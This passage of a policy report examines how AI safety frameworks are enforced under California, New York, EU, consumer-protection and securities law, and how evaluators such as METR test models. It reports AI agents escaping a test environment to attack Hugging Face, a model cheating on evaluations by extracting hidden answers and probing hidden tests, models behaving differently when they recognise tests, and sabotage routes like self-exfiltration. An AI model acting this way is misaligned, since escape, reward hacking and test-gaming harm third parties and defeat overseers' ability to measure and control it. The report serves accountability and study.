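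OpenAI's handling of the sentence is harder to defend than its reading of it. It could have settled the ambiguity before the release, but it did so in a document published with the model, and chose the reading that allowed the release. If it had amended the framework first and published a justification within 30 days, it would probably have had a good defence, even if critics hated the amendment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly called the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company may adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

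The Attorney General's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any case over GPT-5.3-Codex since, so the clause's meaning is still unsettled. The office has been building expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report on Attorney General Rob Bonta's interview with Reuters. The office's main action against OpenAI so far concerns a different event.

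### How a breach would come to light

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the rule and the classification that triggered it. Many breaches would not be detectable from published information. SB 53 does not provide for inspections or require any agency to check regularly whether developers follow their frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, and it may review reports from the public. It also receives developers' summaries of risk from internal use, but the statute does not require it to verify them. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined details of incidents. Separate proposals, including Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside audits.

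Developers can fail to notice an incident, and the 15-day deadline for reporting it starts only when they discover it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

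It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack, even though the agents attacked another company for days. No death or injury has been linked to the attack, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident, and the damage would have to be enormous to meet the definition of a catastrophe. The remaining kind is deception of the developer. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that the way they did so demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly dispute both.

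California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

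The heading of the complaint cites those two laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. The choice of laws seems to reflect the remedies the state wants. SB 53 offers it only a fine (section 22757.15), but in this suit the state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

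The investigation has uncovered more than OpenAI first disclosed, though how much more is disputed. The complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These are the company's own reports, and nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate attacks. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled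 on these claims.

If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, the attorney general could not establish how many incidents there had been, even with a formal investigation, a cooperative victim and months of press coverage. A missed safety test with no victim would be far harder to find, and somebody would have to tell the state where to look.

### Whistleblowers

The person who reports a violation would most likely be an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a protected employee there could report a skipped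 evaluation that the framework required, even if no one had been hurt.

The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. At large developers, staff can also report anonymously inside the company and receive monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see these reports every quarter, except those that accuse them.

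SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would probably have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 leaves in place and that protects employees more generally when they report violations of law.

The new provisions also protect employees only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so an Anthropic employee who told METR about a breach would lack this protection unless METR counted as one of the listed recipients. METR's own staff inside Anthropic may see more of the company than many of its employees do, but the ban on retaliation apparently does not cover them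 because Anthropic does not employ them. What they may reveal depends mainly on their agreement with the company.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. As her office announced in December 2025, the maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the state's Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements.

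Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols, as in California. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The shorter deadline would help during an ongoing incident, but it would have made no difference in July before Hugging Face called.

New York will also have a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to assess large developers and publish annual reports. California has no exact equivalent. If the office's staff ask for test records and compare them with each developer's framework, they could find breaches that no whistleblower or victim reports. They will add little if they mostly read what developers have already published. It is too early to tell which they will do.

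In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal one. Two similar state laws are easier for companies to comply with than two conflicting ones, which weakens one of the main arguments for having federal law override them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could still pre-empt these state laws, meaning override them with federal law. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

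The first serious attempt to pre-empt state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court to rule against the laws or Congress to override them.

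By October 2026, Bonta's office had counted three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It said it had opposed all three and was still monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law. But the month before, Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general had also written to Congress, asking it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately.

Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow those instead. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would still be violating SB 53. Congress could take a similar approach to frameworks by creating a national duty to publish and follow one. If it barred state AI laws without replacing them, developers in the United States could go back to treating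 their frameworks as voluntary. General laws, like the ones in the suit against OpenAI, might survive such a ban because they apply to every business, but they do not require anyone to have a framework.

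## European, consumer-protection and securities law

A developer that sells its models in the European Union must obey the EU AI Act, whatever Congress decides about American state laws. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable models and could do large-scale harm. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

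### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Article 55 leaves a lot open, such as how long a test should last and who should run it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. (The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.)

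The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report by the Arabic news site Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs, but must show in some other way that it meets them. In practice, it has to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods are good enough. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission would at first treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith and would help them instead of penalising them. The firm thought this might create a two-tier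 system.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest argument that it has complied with Article 55, though it could still try to make another.

### What a signatory must write and follow

The Code requires each signatory to write a framework, and its requirements for the contents are more demanding than SB 53's. For the main risks, the framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the developer's model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier, estimate when the developer will have a model beyond its current highest tier, and explain who is responsible for managing the risks. METR (2025) has released a sample framework into the public domain, which signatories can use as a starting point.

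Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The framework Anthropic gives the AI Office must therefore cover the radiological, nuclear and cyber risks that the company dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The AI Office receives the full framework, without redactions, within five business days of the company adopting or changing it. Each new version must come with an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must also do its own check of whether it has followed the framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them.

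The most important promise, in Measure 4.2, is that a signatory will develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped from its own policy, and it has no exception for a race against careless competitors. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could satisfy the measure with lenient ones. But it must justify them, with a safety margin, to a regulator that has read the unredacted text. This improves on a voluntary policy, although the signatory still makes the decision.

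The Code is also stricter than California law about reporting incidents. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count if the Act covers a model that the developer is still testing, but lawyers dispute whether it does.

### Appendix 3.5 on independent evaluators

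Appendix 3.5 of the Code replaces phrases like "as appropriate" with a duty on signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to keep confidential any commercial secrets they need to access.

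The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum, but a signatory that gave evaluators four days would be expected to explain why.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company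 releasing the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it may not need to repeat everything for the other two.

This seems reasonable, and a developer should not be able to use it for a new model that is clearly more capable than any it has already assessed. There is a small loophole for models on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Such a model can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe. Models that old are now far behind the leading ones, so the loophole matters less with every release.

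The other exception covers a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is probably the harder one to police because the developer judges who counts as qualified, though it must explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator.

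After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These rules cover only the testing of models, and Appendix 3.5 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether a signatory follows its own framework.

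### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model's access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The Commission can fine a company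 for a misleading answer, but sending a request does not mean it has found a violation.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the safety requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and had both already handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. The Commission received their latest replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

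The next step would be formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open them against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. The agents in both companies' incidents were models in testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader theory, that the escapes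 show the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research.

If the lawyers are right, the Act may not apply to much of what any developer does with an unreleased model. The Code covers development and internal use, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

### When a false promise is deceptive

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55, but section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in most industries. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

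The FTC could most easily challenge a false statement about the past or present. If a system card said that outsiders had tested a model for three weeks when they had tested it for only four days, the FTC could check the claim against the record. A broken promise would be harder to challenge, as it is under SB 53's ban on false statements, because the FTC would need to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it. The best evidence would be in internal emails and budgets.

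The FTC can avoid some of this difficulty. For years it has brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, on the theory that customers read such a policy as a description of what the company does. A safety framework is a similar document. But a developer can answer that it had warned the framework might change, that "as appropriate" was not a definite commitment, or that the framework's biological weapons threshold did not lead anyone to buy a coding assistant. The last objection is serious because many of these safeguards protect third parties more than customers. A promise to monitor agents that work inside a customer's own systems would be easier to call material.

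Even a successful case might not cost the developer much at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order.

The FTC has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions. An official confirmed the probe to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack was probably not the original reason for it. Little else is known, and the probe's scope does not imply that the FTC suspects any particular company of breaking a promise.

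### What changes when a developer sells shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company must publish before offering shares to the public, and it planned to list in November. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the filing contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose, whereas investors suing over statements outside the offering documents usually have to show intent or recklessness.

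If a developer stated in its S-1 that it follows its framework, but had secretly skipped a test the framework required, the statement would be false. Investors could sue if the truth came out and the shares fell. The possibility of such a suit gives a framework some legal force that it lacks as a web page, and gives lawyers a financial reason to look for breaches.

The filing also protects Anthropic by warning investors what might go wrong. These warnings fill nearly a third of its 335 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that it makes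 judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

An investor who bought shares after reading the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing would struggle to claim that the company had promised adequate safeguards. Courts often reject claims about predictions that came with specific warnings, although the stronger protection that Congress gave to forecasts in 1995 does not cover initial public offerings. Warnings do not excuse a false statement about the present, and they can be misleading if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic seems to have avoided this problem with the summer's cybersecurity incidents, which the filing cites as an example of what autonomous models can do (described in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing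 warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

A more basic limitation of securities law is that it compensates investors for losses, not the public for danger. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" how much the company's research was accelerating, NDTV reported. That could matter a great deal for safety, but it would be hard for investors to show a loss, because they might well have paid more for the shares had they known progress was faster.

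Shareholders will also have little control over management. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If he is right, an investor has no grounds to complain that Anthropic did not slow down while its competitors kept going.

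Candour about risk can work against a company elsewhere, though. Virkkunen said industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be marketing, and that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### Why the public usually cannot sue

A published framework is usually not a contract with the public. A contract requires an agreement between parties, and normally each side must give or promise something in return. Publishing a policy does not create such an agreement with everyone who reads it, and developers generally reserve the right to change the text. Someone who relied on the promise and was harmed as a result might have a claim without a contract, but they would struggle to prove that they had based decisions on a company's biology tests.

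Paying customers do have a contract, the terms of service, but it need not include the framework and often limits the company's liability. A large customer or a government could insist on a clause requiring the developer to follow its framework, and could then sue over a breach. Other members of the public could not enforce that clause unless the contract was meant to benefit them. People injured by a model may be able to sue for negligence, and the developer's failure to follow its framework could be useful evidence, but they could sue only after the harm had happened.

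### How large a fine matters

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, but it can be used to compare the maximum penalties for a developer of about that size.

| | California, one violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1 million | $2.1 billion |
| Share of annual revenue | About 0.0014% | 3% |
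| Time needed to earn it | About 7.5 minutes | About 11 days |

The European maximum is 2,100 times larger. An actual fine on OpenAI would depend on its turnover in the previous financial year, which was probably lower. Anthropic's revenue is better documented. Hindustan Times put it at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If the second half only matched the first, 3% of the year's total would be just under $1 billion.

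A company that thinks only about money will compare the gain from breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If waiting three weeks for outside tests would cost the $70 billion developer $200 million in profit, a $2.1 billion fine would make it wait as long as the chance of paying was above about 10%. If the likely fine were a tenth of that maximum, the chance would have to be above 95%. California's $1 million fine would not be enough even if the developer were certain to pay it.

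Real companies also care about their reputation, and many of their employees care about safety, so this understates how often they will comply. But it shows why a huge maximum fine can achieve little if a regulator rarely finds violations or hesitates to punish them. The Commission may well hesitate, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

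The AI Office has several ways to find violations. It receives a report on each new model, can demand documents and run its own tests, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It needs skilled staff to use these methods, and in 2025 the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Much of what the office reads comes from the developers. It would probably hear about a skipped test only from the developer, an employee, or an evaluator who had expected to run it.

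## How evaluators test models and review risk reports

An outside evaluator can test only the model that the developer provides. In early 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested earlier versions of GPT-4 for power-seeking, which roughly means gaining resources or influence that nobody intended a model to have. It did no fine-tuning and did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in its system card, which METR quotes, that weaknesses in such areas had held the earlier versions back, and that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities. OpenAI published the card along with the model, so customers had GPT-4 before anyone outside the company had done the test that OpenAI thought necessary.

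### What evaluators receive and how long they need

Evaluators now have better access to models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions. Testers want an unrestricted version because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI also answered written questions and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested recent OpenAI models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

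METR's best-known test takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. They adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory the runs take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, and people have to check any run that looks suspicious.

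An evaluator with only four days would have to cut something, such as the practice tasks or the checks for cheating. A simple problem with the tools could then make the model look weaker than it is, or undetected cheating could make it look stronger. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days, which seems about right for a test like this, since the evaluator also has to interpret the results and write them up.

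### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs to do the task. The suite that METR used until late 2026 had over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program could score. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of these tasks as quickly as they could, and used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it had no reliable times, it used experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

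METR then fits the curve p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) to each model's results. Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks a quarter as long as h or shorter, so a model with a long 50% horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

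The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can handle, though people often take it for the length of time the model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon also averages over tasks on which a model's performance varies widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

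These tasks are tidier than most real work. METR's experts have as little background knowledge as a new employee, so someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. METR has also found that models do worse when tasks are messier and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

Developers' own data support this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real research, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right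 that the horizons overstate what a model can do on an ordinary research project. But OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, and a success rate that doubled in seven months does not suggest slow progress.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, either by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score it. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

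| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks could reliably measure |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. No way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated is clearly correct. Counting them as failures probably understates its ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with solving problems that it avoided. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more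 than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not far ahead of others.

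This judgment was probably right, but it depends partly on the developer's own scores and partly on an assumption that the model had followed the trend. Someone who reasons this way could miss a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind of model thresholds are most needed to catch.

### The new tasks of November 2026

Even a model that never cheats can be hard to measure. To find a model's upper limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

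METR built a new task suite in response, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results on 20 November. The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

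These additions help evaluators judge whether a model has reached a threshold for automated research. The old tasks mostly measured coding, but a model that can write good code for days and can't choose a worthwhile experiment may greatly speed up a laboratory without being able to replace its researchers. However, METR's staff now have to score some of the work themselves, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement than an automatic check.

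Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR treats the average human time for a task as exact, even if only a few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger experts, which might change the doubling rate too.

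So METR's trend is more trustworthy than its score for any single model. This makes a framework harder to enforce, because the developer has to decide about a single model.

### From the result to the release

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed its Critical threshold, so it was free to disagree with METR about GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made its own determination for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it released to customers at its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were both reassuring, so neither case shows how OpenAI would respond to a warning.

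Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. This proves that the model can do it, but failure would not have proved that it couldn't, because the testers might have given it poor tools or too little time. The Institute describes even these results as the minimum the model can do.

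A developer therefore can't show that a model is safe just by reporting that outside evaluators found no dangerous ability. It also has to explain why they would have found one if it existed, and what would protect people if they missed it. Developers make that argument in their risk reports.

### Reviewing a risk report

Reviewing a risk report is more like refereeing a scientific paper than running an experiment. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It described nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. For all nine, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to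 have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) describes the private evidence Anthropic shared. This included the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and the material behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. METR also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's responses to the list of assumptions.

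For each claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether it agreed. It agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not make this obvious. METR thought this unlikely.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. So a review can improve a report without readers seeing what was corrected or how well the developer reasoned before someone checked its work.

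In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version it first received and another of a revised version, and recommended that people read the first review. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might behave better when it recognises a test, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

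METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company doesn't have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model or start using it internally. The tests may also be getting less informative. METR reported in a November 2026 entry in its *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

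### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how Anthropic used its models internally. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

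- Too few people had taken part.
- The answer options were too coarse.
- The framing of the survey was a problem.
- METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to questions like these.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which can noticeably change the result of a small survey. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might reveal a change earlier, since a staff survey is likely to show an acceleration only once it is well under way.

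METR found a gap in the argument as well. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model could fully automate research, but had overlooked the possibility that a model might greatly accelerate AI research before then. (METR later spent 11 weeks studying that acceleration at Anthropic, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes.)

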